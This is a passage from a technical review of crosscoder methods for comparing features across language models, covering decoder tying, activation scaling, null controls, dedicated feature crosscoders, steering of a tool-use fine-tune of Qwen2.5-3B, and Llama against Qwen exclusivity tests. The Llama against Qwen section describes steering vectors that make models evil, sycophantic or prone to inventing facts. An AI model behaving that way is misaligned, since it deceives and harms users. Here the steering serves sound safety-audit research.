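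Two models that start from different random weights resemble the rotated copy in this respect, because nothing in their training makes "Canada" point the same way in both. We should expect a low cosine even when a feature is shared, so it can't be evidence against sharing. The crosscoder's original design allows for this, since it matches features by when they fire. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature's direction drifts substantially even between the layers of a single model, including layers where its decoder norm stays strong. In the synthetic data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, larger rotations lowered the cosines of features that were shared by construction.

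The researchers could still be right that the standard crosscoder overestimated sharing. BatchTopK can merge two different features that fire on the same tokens into a single latent. Such a latent would also have a cosine near zero, so the cosine doesn't distinguish it from a latent for a feature the models share.

One could fit a rotation to half of the shared latents' decoder pairs and test whether it predicts the other half. A rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters and each decoder pair supplies about 500 constraints, so a few hundred pairs would be enough, and these two models provide thousands. If the models represent most things the same way up to a rotation, correctly matched latents should fit it and fused ones should fit poorly. The paper does not try this, and real models may differ by more than a rotation.

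### What tied decoder vectors do in unrelated coordinates

Designated shared latents assume that both models use the same direction. Suppose a shared feature has direction $u$ in the dense model and $v$ in the MoE, both of length 1 and at right angles. A tied latent has to use one vector for both, and the vector with the least total error is the midpoint:

$$d = \frac{u+v}{2}$$

This leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, so the tied latent explains half of the feature. An exclusive latent that reconstructed the feature perfectly in one model and contributed nothing in the other would do equally well. An ordinary shared latent, with $u$ for one model and $v$ for the other, would explain all of it.

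The remainder is $(u-v)/2$ for the dense model and $(v-u)/2$ for the MoE. These vectors have equal lengths and opposite directions, so a second, untied latent that supplies them has a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and a cosine of −1 between its decoder vectors.

The researchers observed this pattern. Their designated latents had cosines of about 1, which tying guarantees. The other latents in the shared range did not have high cosines, and some had cosines of about −1. Chance can't produce cosines near −1 in 512 dimensions, where only about one random pair in 20,000 has a cosine further from zero than 0.18. The paper offers no explanation, and the one given here is inferred from the loss. If it is right, neither latent describes how a model represents the feature, because one holds the average of two unrelated directions and the other holds half their difference.

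The same arithmetic may explain why the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 used for Claude failed for the dense and MoE pair. That ratio led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, so the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7. The table compares the L1 penalty for one ordinary shared latent with the penalty for a tied latent plus its untied partner. Both options reconstruct the feature perfectly.

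| Penalty ratio | One ordinary shared latent | Tied latent plus partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

At the Claude ratios, splitting the feature reduces the penalty by about a quarter and uses two active latents instead of one. At a ratio of 0.7, it reduces the penalty by less than 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that less similar models need a stronger penalty on the shared latents. A more specific reason is that a tied latent describes the wrong direction in at least one model, so a low penalty on it leads the crosscoder to use bad latents more often.

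Tying also affects the reported counts. Every designated latent has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0.5, so the 18,940 shared latents include all the designated ones, whose number the researchers chose. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser option that requires only equal decoder lengths. This would avoid averaging the directions, but the designated latents would still be labeled shared because of the design, not the data.

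### When one model's activations are larger

Because the angle is uninformative, the labels depend only on decoder lengths, which vary with the scale of each model's activations. If one model's activations are ten times larger, a perfectly shared feature has decoder vectors of lengths 1 and 10 and a score of 0.95, so it looks exclusive.

With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, a much smaller difference in activation scale is enough to affect which latents count as exclusive. The paper mentions no rescaling of the activations. Suppose the dense model's activations had norms 20 per cent larger. A latent would then count as dense-only if the dense model represented it 1.4 times as strongly as the MoE did, relative to each model's own activations, while an MoE-only latent would need a factor of 2 in the other direction. Such a mismatch could account for part of the gap between 3,226 and 910, but we can't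 tell how much without the activation norms.

Differences in activation scale also change what the crosscoder learns. Squared error grows with the square of activation size, so if one model's activations are ten times larger, the same relative error in that model adds a hundred times as much to the loss. The crosscoder will therefore use most of its latents to reconstruct that model's activations. An L1 penalty would also shrink many of the other model's decoder vectors to zero.

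Delisle and Tan trained L1 crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B and measured decoder lengths in the original units. At the middle of their three penalty weights, 7.1 per cent of latents were exclusive to the later layer and only 0.06 per cent to the earlier one. This difference may reflect scale, because activations usually grow from layer to layer, which would push the scores toward the later layer. But the model also computes new features between the two layers, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

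The usual remedy is to rescale both models' activations to the same average length, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for the layers of one model. This removes differences in overall scale, but not differences in how the models spread their activation across features. In many language models, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the activation.

This direction comes from massive activations, very large values in a few dimensions and a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, in the middle layers of ten models. It ranged from 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to about 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model and its fine-tune probably have similar shares, so the effect largely cancels when they are compared, but it may not cancel between independently trained models.

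The table shows what could follow if both models are scaled to the same total variance and an ordinary shared feature takes up the same fraction of the variance outside PC1 in each. The values are calculated from the published variance shares and are not crosscoder results.

| Pair | Variance outside PC1 | Ratio of feature strengths | Score for a shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B | 30% and 22% | 1.2 | 0.57 |
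| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.1% and 0.11% | 5.3 | 0.90 |
| The same, without first tokens | 97% and 0.3% | 18 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% and 0.11% | 16 | 0.97 |

In the last three rows, normalizing leaves ordinary shared features looking exclusive to the model with the smaller PC1. Leaving out the first token of each text worsens this for Llama and Qwen, because it removes almost all of Llama's massive activations, while Qwen also has them on later tokens. Dividing by the median length instead of the average would help where only a few tokens are extreme.

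Delisle and Tan also tested directly whether separate scales fix the problem. They trained TopK crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, using either one output scale for both halves or a separate scale for each. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one raised the reconstruction error, and counted how many of the top 50 reappeared in crosscoders trained from other random starting weights.

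| Pair | One scale | Separate scales | PC1 removed from each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% |
| Two copies, PC1 doubled in one | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% |
| Earlier and final checkpoint | 2.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% |

With either kind of scaling, only one or two of the 50 most important latents reappeared. A crosscoder can build a single dominant direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination differs between training runs. Across the whole dictionary, between 60 and 73 per cent of latents reappeared with or without PC1, so the instability is concentrated among the top-ranked latents, where an auditor would probably start. Removing a random direction instead of PC1 did not help.

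Removing PC1 also cut the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 35–45 per cent to 27–31 per cent. High overall explained variance can hide this error. One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of Qwen's variance but missed a third of the variance outside PC1. The 87 per cent explained for the dense and MoE pair might also overstate how well the crosscoder fits. If PC1 held 70 per cent of the variance there and the crosscoder reconstructed it perfectly, the crosscoder would explain only 57 per cent of the rest. It is an open question whether five-layer models have massive activations on this scale.

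Each model's PC1 can be computed from its own activations, so the correction needs no common coordinates. For an independent pair, it would make sense to remove PC1 from each model first and then equalize the scale of what remains. Delisle and Tan's four pairs all come from one model, so this procedure is untested on independently trained models, where it would matter most. It also wouldn't remove real differences in how strongly the two models represent a particular feature.

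### Latent scaling in a foreign space

On Gemma, latent scaling identified latents that decoder norms had mislabelled as exclusive. As written, it doesn't work for an independent pair, because its coefficient $\beta$ depends on the dot product $d_j^A \cdot y_i^B$ between a latent's decoder vector in model A and model B's activation on token $i$. If model A's activations have 4,096 dimensions and model B's have 3,584, this product is undefined and the code will not run.

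The test is more dangerous when the models have equal widths, because the formula then returns a number. Suppose a crosscoder labels a latent exclusive to model A, but model B has the same feature at the same strength in an unrelated direction $v$. The coefficient for A is 1. The coefficient for B is $d_j^A \cdot v$, which in 512 dimensions is typically about 0.04 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. The ratio is far below the limits of 0.2 and 0.5 that Minder and colleagues set, so the false label passes. Other features in B add some noise, but it is unrelated to whether B has the feature. In wide models, almost every latent labelled exclusive would pass the test, whether or not the label is correct.

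Minder and colleagues calibrated the test by running it on shared latents. The same check on an independent pair of models would show that the test no longer works there, because the shared latents would also score near zero.

### Letting the direction vary

The natural repair is to stop assuming that B uses A's direction and to look for the best direction in B instead. What follows is an argument from the formula, not a published result. For each latent, replace the single number $\beta$ with a free vector $w$ in model B's space:

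$$w_j^B = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\| f_j(x_i)\, w - (y_i^B - \bar y^B)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,(y_i^B - \bar y^B)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

Here $\bar y^B$ is B's average activation. If we didn't subtract it, every latent would score well just by predicting the average. For a latent that is either on or off, $w_j^B$ is B's average activation on the tokens where the latent fires, minus its average on all tokens. The ratio $\|w_j^B\| / \|w_j^A\|$, with $w_j^A$ computed the same way in A, works for any two widths and doesn't depend on how either space is rotated.

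The weakness is that both models process the same text. The tokens where a latent fires in A usually share some property besides the one that makes it fire, and B will represent that other property.

Suppose a latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens, all of them in computer code, which makes up 10 per cent of the text. Both models have a general code feature with strength 2. Only model A has the latent's own feature, which has strength 1 and is at right angles to the code feature. On the tokens where the latent fires, the code feature is 1.8 above its average in both models, and in A the latent's own feature is 0.99 above its average. The free vector therefore has length 1.8 in B and $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 0.99^2} = 2.05$ in A.

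| | Ratio with A's direction | Ratio with a free direction |
|---|---|---|
| B has the feature too (false exclusive) | close to 0 | 1.00 |
| B has only the code feature (true exclusive) | close to 0 | 0.88 |

The old test classifies both latents as truly exclusive, while the new one makes both look shared. Real latents overlap with many other features, so a difference between 0.88 and 1 would be hard to see in them.

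Subtracting the contributions of all the other latents first, as the error ratio does, would remove the code feature and bring the value for the true exclusive latent down to 0. But the resulting measure, like the error ratio, could not detect latent decoupling, and in a BatchTopK crosscoder it would mostly give the same information as the decoder norm.

A better control would compare the tokens where the latent fires with similar tokens where it doesn't, such as other code. In the example, this correctly gives a length of 1 in A and 0 in B. But someone has to choose the right comparison for each latent, and a free direction in B has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can pick up any remaining difference, including which words appear.

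This comes from a disagreement about what it means for B to contain the latent's content. If the content only has to be readable from B's activations, very few latents will ever be exclusive, because B has seen the same words. If B must have its own direction for the content, the test needs an independent way to determine where that direction should lie. A stitching map, which translates A's whole activation space into B's with one set of weights, is a compromise between using the fixed direction and fitting a separate direction for each latent.

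### A null crosscoder as a control

Another way to control for false exclusives is to count how many appear when no real ones exist. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) use such a control while studying how language changed in parliamentary speeches in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish between 1803 and 2026. They feed sentences to a multilingual language model and train a crosscoder on its activations, with one decoder vector per language or historical period instead of one per model.

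To avoid problems already described, they rescale each language's activations separately and use BatchTopK, which is meant to prevent shrinkage. They call a latent specific to one language if its longest decoder vector is at least four times as long as the second longest, and repeat the count with factors of 2, 3, 6 and 8 to see how much it depends on the cut-off. They also apply latent scaling to every specific latent, and relabel it as shared if its direction helps to explain the other languages' activations. This works because all the activations come from the same model and share coordinates.

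The control is a second, "null" crosscoder trained in the same way on the same data, with the same dictionary size but with the language labels shuffled. Each real training example holds one sentence from each language, but in the null data any position can hold a sentence from any language, so no position differs systematically from another. Any language-specific latents in the null crosscoder must therefore be artifacts. Bhatia and colleagues accept the real crosscoder's division into shared and specific latents only if it has at least twice as many specific latents as the null. Otherwise, they mark the analyses that depend on the division as unsupported, but don't conclude that the languages are the same.

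This control is especially important here because the sentences in each example have similar lengths and broad topics but are not translations of one another. A latent for some detail of the English sentence does little to help reconstruct the German one, so training favors separate latents for each position even if the languages do not differ. The null data have the same mismatch, so comparing the two counts roughly cancels out its effect.

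The rule is lenient. If the null has 100 specific latents and the real crosscoder has 200, the result passes, even though half of the 200 could be artifacts. The null also doesn't identify which latents those are. Bhatia and colleagues state the rule but do not report the null counts, so it is unclear by how much their crosscoders passed.

The control cannot be applied to two models just by changing the labels. Shuffling the text, so that model A reads one token while model B reads another, would destroy the features they share. Nearly every latent would become exclusive, so the real crosscoder could never have twice as many exclusive latents as the control. Shuffling the models, so that each half of the crosscoder receives A's activation on some tokens and B's on others, is impossible if the widths differ. If the widths match, each half has to represent two unrelated coordinate systems.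 This is harder than the real task and needs more latents, so the counts would not be comparable.

An artificial second model avoids both problems. In their synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken imitate a different architecture by passing the concept vectors through a random affine map, which mixes the coordinates and adds an offset. One could apply such a map to model A's real activations, choosing it to match B's width and scale. Every feature would then be shared, so any exclusive latent would be spurious.

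This null is probably too easy to beat. The second half would be an exact function of the first, so features would fire at the same times in both, whereas differences in when features fire seem to cause many of the mirrored latents in fine-tuned pairs. Delisle and Tan's crosscoders learned no exclusive latents from two identical copies. If the null count is zero here too, any real pair with even one exclusive latent passes the test.

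A more demanding baseline would be to train a second dense model on the same billion tokens from different random weights, and then train a crosscoder on the two dense models. If about 3,000 of that crosscoder's latents scored above 0.7 or below 0.3, the 3,226 dense-only latents would be weak evidence of a difference between the architectures. Some latents exclusive to one of the two dense models might be real, because training can produce different features by chance, so this baseline measures ordinary variation between runs as well as false labels. The extra run takes little computing power for five-layer models, but only a developer with the training data and enough computing power could train a second Llama or Qwen.

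## Crosscoders with latents reserved for each model: synthetic tests and a fine-tuned pair

Researchers can also choose which latents are exclusive before training a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken do this with their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which reserves some latents for each model. They built it to compare models with different architectures, but also tested it on synthetic data, where they knew which features were exclusive.

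### How a DFC reserves latents

A DFC splits its dictionary into latents reserved for model A ($R_A$), latents reserved for model B ($R_B$) and shared latents ($S$). Each model's reconstruction uses only its own reserved latents and the shared ones:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{j \in R_A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^A + b^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{j \in R_B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

The encoder follows the same division, so a latent reserved for A reads only A's activations. BatchTopK controls sparsity, and the loss is

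$$\|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the last term revives latents that have stopped firing.

This design cuts off a gradient. Suppose a latent in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder has no decoder vector in B. Each time the latent fires, the gradient of the loss with respect to that missing vector is

$$-2 f_j\,(h^B - \hat h^B)$$

The bracket is B's reconstruction error, so each training step adds a little of that error to the vector. Unless the errors cancel over the tokens where the latent fires, the vector grows. This may be why Jiralerspong and Bricken almost never see a length of exactly zero in standard crosscoders. When they compared Llama with Qwen, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average norm ratio of 0.89, which corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one. A DFC holds the vector at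 zero, so B's error never affects a latent reserved for A.

Reserving latents also protects exclusive features from competition. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so it usually gets the dictionary entry when it competes with an exclusive one, but in a DFC it can't take a reserved entry. One of a shared latent's two vectors can still become very short, so an exclusive feature can end up in the shared group, where an auditor who checks only the reserved latents would miss it.

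### The synthetic test

Jiralerspong and Bricken created 2,048 features as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The two models share 1,946 of them, and each model has another 51 of its own. For each data point, the simulation picks a few features, gives each a random strength between 0 and 1, and adds up their vectors. The paper gives the average number of active features as 5 in one place and about 20 in another. Some features are more common than others, and some tend to occur together.

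The random affine map that stands in for a second architecture changes each of B's feature vectors $c$ to

$$c' = Mc + t$$

Here $M$ is a random matrix and $t$ is a random offset. The simulation then rescales the results so that a typical feature has the same length in both models. The researchers generated 800 million pairs of activations and trained each design with five random seeds. The baselines were a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents.

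They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder vector was above 0.8, which is practically impossible by chance in 256 dimensions. They counted a latent as exclusive if its norm ratio was above 0.8 or below 0.2, which means its decoder vector for one model was more than four times as long as its decoder vector for the other. Every reserved latent in a DFC meets this condition automatically.

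The DFC recovered more exclusive features than either baseline. Its lead was largest when there were more features than dictionary latents, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic case. It also usually had more false positives. As printed, the recall formula includes matches with any latent, so an exclusive feature can count as recovered even when its latent is labelled shared.

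All three designs were delayed in learning exclusive features. With 2,048 latents, the DFC shortened this delay but did not remove it. The delay may matter more for real models, because training could end before the crosscoder learns the rarer exclusive features. The synthetic data supplied about 390,000 activation pairs per latent with this many latents, compared with about 760 for Llama and Qwen.

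The comparison with designated shared latents was not quite fair to that baseline. The affine map makes the two models' directions unrelated, so a decoder vector shared by both can at best be the midpoint of a feature's two directions, as with the dense and MoE pair. The midpoint has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with each direction, below the 0.8 required to count as recovering the feature in either model. The baseline might do better on a fine-tuned pair, where most directions match.

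### Two kinds of false positive

Some of the false positives were latents that represented a shared feature for only one model, and others matched no feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the unmatched latents might be easy to spot in real models, because what they respond to would be hard for a language model to describe.

An unmatched latent could combine truly exclusive features rather than be noise. If it combines two equally strong, orthogonal features, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, so it matches neither. Such combinations are more likely in a small dictionary, where features outnumber latents, and a filter that removes latents without a clear meaning would discard them.

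A shared feature in a reserved latent is harder to detect, because the latent has a clear meaning and its decoder norms look perfectly exclusive. To see how these cases arise, suppose that each latent represents one feature, all features are equally strong, and the most common feature appears about eight times as often as the rarest, as the decay rate in the synthetic data implies. Suppose also that training finds the dictionary with the lowest error, that the limit on active latents doesn't matter, and that the DFC reserves 5 per cent of its latents for each model.

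Of the 1,024 latents, model A can use 973 (922 shared and 51 reserved) for its 1,997 features. A latent reserved for A reduces A's error by the same amount whether or not B has the feature. The error is therefore lowest when these latents cover the most common 49 per cent or so of A's features, whether shared or exclusive. These include only 25 of A's 51 exclusive features, so the other 26 reserved latents represent features that B also has.

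In a standard crosscoder, an exclusive feature gets a latent only if it is at least twice as common as the rarest shared feature that has one. The table gives calculated results for several dictionary sizes, not measurements from the paper.

| Latents in the dictionary | Exclusive features recovered, standard | Exclusive features recovered, DFC | Reserved latents that hold shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
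| 512 | 0% | 24% | 51% |
| 1,024 | 18% | 49% | 51% |
| 1,536 | 43% | 73% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 97% | 51% |

The calculation reproduces the pattern in the experiment, with better recall in small dictionaries and more false positives. The false positives arise because the DFC reserves 5 per cent of the dictionary for each model, when only 2.5 per cent of the features are exclusive to each. If it reserved 2.5 per cent, nearly all the false positives would disappear, and with 1,024 latents it would still recover half of the exclusive features. For real models, nobody knows the right share in advance, because it depends on how many features are exclusive.

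### A label that measures nothing

In a standard crosscoder, a latent's norm ratio is a measurement, though a value near 1 is sometimes misleading. In a DFC, researchers fix each reserved latent's ratio at exactly 1 or 0. If a latent reserved for A learns a shared feature, B's version must be represented by other latents or remain in B's reconstruction error. This is latent decoupling again, now caused by the architecture. B's error can't correct it because its gradient no longer reaches the reserved latent.

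When *Delta-Crosscoder* compared two copies of Llama, all its non-shared latents had norm ratios close to 0.5, which correctly indicated no difference. A DFC trained on the same copies would still have all its reserved latents, each with a perfect score. The only sign of a problem might be that many of them never fired, and even that sign would be missing if the dictionary was too small for all the features the copies share.

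Some of the missing information should be recoverable after training. For each latent reserved for A, one could fit a decoder vector for B to B's remaining reconstruction error on the tokens where the latent fires. This approximates the vector that training would have learned if the gradient had not been cut, and a large norm would suggest that B has the feature too. The fit uses B's own coordinates, so the models' directions need not match, and in a DFC it would add information that the decoder norm does not provide.

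The fit would miss a feature that B's reserved latents already reconstruct. In the calculation above, the leftover reserved latents in both models can hold the same shared features, so they would form pairs that fire on the same tokens. Comparing when A's and B's reserved latents fire would find these pairs, and this doesn't require common coordinates either. Neither check would catch a feature that B reconstructs from several latents, as in the earlier Canada example. Both checks follow from the loss and are not published procedures.

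### What a random affine map leaves out

The affine map mainly changes the coordinates, which a crosscoder already handles by using separate decoder vectors for each model. The random matrix also makes B's features overlap slightly more, raising the typical cosine similarity between two of them from about 0.06 to 0.09. But this setup lacks many of the differences that cause trouble in real model pairs.

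The most important difference the simulation leaves out is timing. It draws one strength for each feature and uses it for both models, so a shared feature always appears in both at the same time and with the same strength. In the synthetic data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that both models had but used at different times became exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken's test does not cover this cause of spurious latents.

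The simulated models also have the same width, similar activation scales and no single direction that dominates the variance. Each shared feature is one direction in both models, whereas one real model may use several features to represent what another represents with one. The test therefore probably underestimates the false-positive rates for two models trained independently. The recall advantage may carry over better to real models, since it comes mostly from competition for dictionary entries, which should also occur there.

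### Can filtering remove the false positives?

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives. They argue that in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, and that auditors can filter out spurious latents later. They recommend the DFC as a first screen, followed by tests such as steering, which means strengthening or weakening a latent and seeing how the model's output changes.

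This is reasonable if the filter tests for exclusivity, but steering model A doesn't test for it. If a latent reserved for A holds a shared feature, strengthening it will change A's behaviour just as strengthening an exclusive feature would. Filtering by interpretability has the same weakness. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, both reserved groups contained latents for hacking instructions, and an interpretability filter would keep the latents in both groups. Detecting a shared feature requires evidence from model B.

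Even a good filter can leave mostly spurious latents if exclusive features are rare. Suppose a DFC has 5,000 reserved latents and 100 of them are exclusive. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the exclusive ones and rejects 95 per cent of the others leaves 90 exclusive latents and 245 spurious ones, so only 27 per cent of those it keeps are exclusive. An auditor could still examine all 335, but shouldn't assume each one reflects a difference between the models.

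Filtering also can't recover features that the DFC never placed in a reserved latent. Putting recall first is most justified when an auditor is looking for one serious difference and can check many candidates, and less justified when the aim is to count differences or describe how two models differ overall.

### Tool use in Qwen2.5-3B

There is less evidence on how DFCs perform on fine-tuned pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirrored latents in preliminary experiments with a base model and its fine-tune. *Delta-Crosscoder* states that DFCs do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning in practice, but it does not include a DFC in its comparison. Shportko and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on Qwen2.5-3B and its tool-use fine-tune.

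Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders, 36 DFCs and 12 standard ones. The crosscoders had 8,192 or 16,384 latents and kept 45, 90 or 160 active at a time. The DFCs reserved 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the dictionary for each model. They then scored each model's choice of tools on 100 new prompts, both with its own activations and with the crosscoder's reconstructions.

The trained model chose correctly on 19 per cent of prompts with its own activations, and on an average of 50 per cent with reconstructed ones. All 48 crosscoders improved its score. The researchers suggest that a sparse reconstruction removes noise and keeps the features that matter for calling tools. Alternatively, the reconstruction may push activations towards tool use, because half of the training examples were tool-use text.

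In either case, the gain is a poor measure of fidelity, since a perfect reconstruction would leave the score at 19 per cent. The smaller gain found earlier, when reserved latents were penalized, is therefore closer to the model's score on its own activations, although Shportko and colleagues interpret it as a loss of fidelity.

The base model's score rose too, from 0 to 6.8 per cent on average, without any further training. The researchers call this capability spillover and attribute it to the shared latents, which carry some information about tool use into the base model. They conclude that the reserved latents act as a filter that concentrates the trained model's strongest features but doesn't hold the whole capability.

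A simpler possible explanation for the spillover is that the base model's reconstruction contained information taken directly from the trained model on the same prompt. This would happen if the test computed each shared latent's activation from both models, as crosscoders normally do. The base model might also have contained more information about tools than its score of 0 suggests, because the researchers did not try to prompt it into its best performance. It never produced the required tool-call format, even with reconstructed activations.

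If reserving latents contained the capability, spillover should be lower in the DFCs. It averaged 6.1 points for the DFCs and 8.9 for the standard crosscoders, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The published results for individual crosscoders give even less reason to expect an effect, because half of the standard crosscoders had no L1 penalty, while every DFC had one on its shared latents. The table separates these groups.

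| Type of crosscoder | Number trained | Average spillover, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no L1 penalty | 6 | 11.5 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 6 | 6.3 |
| DFC, 3% reserved per model | 12 | 6.0 |
| DFC, 5% reserved per model | 12 | 4.4 |
| DFC, 10% reserved per model | 12 | 8.0 |

With an L1 penalty, the standard crosscoders had almost the same spillover as the DFCs, and reserving more latents did not consistently reduce it. The spillover figure for the standard crosscoders is uncertain, however, because the base-model scores for those six crosscoders repeat exactly across the two dictionary sizes, which may be an error in the published table.

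### One latent against 33

Shportko and colleagues also tested how many latents they needed to steer the trained model towards correct tool use. They multiplied the contributions of chosen latents by a constant and measured the change in the model's score on 40 prompts. The table gives the best result for several groups of latents at layer 13.

| Latents strengthened | Number | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
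| DFC, reserved for the trained model | 1 | 65.0 |
| DFC, reserved for the trained model | 7 | 47.5 |
| DFC, shared | 5 | 47.5 |
| DFC, shared | 38 | 62.5 |
| Standard crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 |
| Standard crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 |
| Standard crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 |

A single reserved latent thus had nearly the same effect as 33 latents from the standard crosscoder when the researchers multiplied its contribution by 32 and the group's by 6. One reserved latent raised the score by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested.

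But the standard crosscoder may need fewer than 33 latents to match the DFC, because the researchers tested no group sizes between 9 and 33. With only 40 prompts, each of the two best results is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction, and the researchers did not retest them on new prompts. The two designs had almost identical average effects across all the combinations tested on both.

The DFC can therefore make a behaviour easier to control without confining it to the reserved latents. Strengthening 38 of its shared latents had nearly as much effect as strengthening reserved ones. The DFC in this steering test also had the largest spillover of the 48 crosscoders, at 20 points.

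The reserved latent that worked best fires mainly on formatting, such as the markers that open a tool call. Reinforcement learning may have created this feature, or the base model may already have had it and used it less. The researchers steered only the trained model, and that experiment can't distinguish these cases. For this pair, latent scaling could test whether the base model has the feature, because fine-tuning probably left most directions in place.

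## Llama against Qwen: checking exclusive latents without a known answer

Latent scaling can't check a DFC trained on Llama and Qwen, because the two models' coordinates are unrelated. There is also no list of true features, as there was for the synthetic data. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used behaviour as evidence. They translated a latent's direction from one model into the other and checked whether it changed both models' output in the same way.

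### Two pairs of models

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built the last of these models on Qwen3-8B, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents, of which about 200 fired per token. The main DFCs reserved 5 per cent of the latents, about 6,550, for each model. The training data were 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat logs. Where the tokenizers split the same text differently, for example if one encoded "1989" as one token and the other as two, the researchers paired the last tokens of the matching pieces.

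They scaled both models' activations to the same median length and excluded any activation more than twice that long from the loss. Some of Qwen's massive activations were ten times the median, mostly on the first token of a text. The DFC and a standard crosscoder then fitted the Llama and Qwen data equally well, each recovering 81.7 per cent of the variance.

### Testing the shared latents

If the shared latents matched the two models' features badly, almost anything could look exclusive. To test the matching, the researchers took three steering vectors from Llama that make it evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinating. They had found these vectors without a crosscoder, and none was already in the dictionary, since the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38.

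To translate a vector $v$, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i c_i} \qquad\qquad c_i = \cos\left(d_i^{\text{Llama}}, v\right)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of $v$. Steering Qwen with the translated vectors produced flattery, malice and invented Nobel Prize winners, much as the original vectors had in Llama.

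This is good evidence that the crosscoder had matched some directions correctly across unrelated coordinates. But the three translations used only 29 of the roughly 118,000 shared latents, and they don't test the reserved latents. It is also not always clear what transferred. The ten latents for hallucination mostly concern formal, corporate or list-like writing, so Qwen may have received a writing style that makes invented facts more likely.

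### From a decoder vector to a score

The researchers needed a translation for the reserved latents that didn't depend on the crosscoder, so they used a stitching map, following *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). The method trains two affine maps together to predict each model's activations from the other's. An extra penalty encourages the maps to undo each other.

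To score a Llama latent, the researchers pass its decoder vector through the map to get a vector for Qwen. They steer Llama with the original and Qwen with the translation, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then reads both sets of answers and rates how similarly their meaning changed, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical. Its instructions are to ignore any loss of coherence and any difference in the strength at which the change appears. The exclusivity score is

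$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

A latent that moves both models towards the same subject therefore scores 1, and one whose effect does not transfer scores 5. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

They drew 500 latents from each group (shared, Llama-exclusive and Qwen-exclusive) in both the DFC and the standard crosscoder. They sampled the DFC's exclusive latents at random from its reserved latents, and chose the standard crosscoder's exclusive latents by the most extreme norm ratios. They then dropped latents that had stopped firing, latents whose written descriptions matched their triggering text poorly, and latents that did not steer their own model in a recognizable direction. Without the last filter, a latent with no clear effect in either model could have been mistaken for an exclusive one.

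Most of the DFC's remaining exclusive latents scored 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's exclusive latents had two peaks, with fewer latents at 5 and many more at 1 than the DFC had. The two designs' shared latents had almost identical scores.

The standard crosscoder's most extreme latents were not very exclusive, judging by their decoder norms. The average norm ratio was 0.165 for the 500 latents most biased towards Qwen and 0.89 for the 500 most biased towards Llama. A ratio of 0.165 means that the Llama vector is still about a fifth as long as the Qwen vector. A latent with either average ratio would not count as exclusive under the cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 that Anthropic's researchers used for Claude.

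The latents that scored 1 are the most informative, because an unrelated vector is unlikely to push Qwen towards the same subject as Llama by accident. A successful transfer is therefore strong evidence that both models can use the feature. The tested latents had the most lopsided decoder norms in the dictionary, yet many were shared. So the fault found in fine-tuned pairs also occurs in an independent pair, even when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty.

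### How a shared feature can score 5

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence, because the map can fail even when both models have the feature. One reason is that models represent more features than they have dimensions. Suppose Llama has three features in a plane, two common ones at right angles and a rare one halfway between them. Qwen represents the same features in three directions at right angles, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Each feature appears on its own with strength 1, and most tokens have none of them, which keeps the map's offset near zero. If the rare feature is $r$ times as frequent as each common one, the best linear map turns Llama's direction for it into

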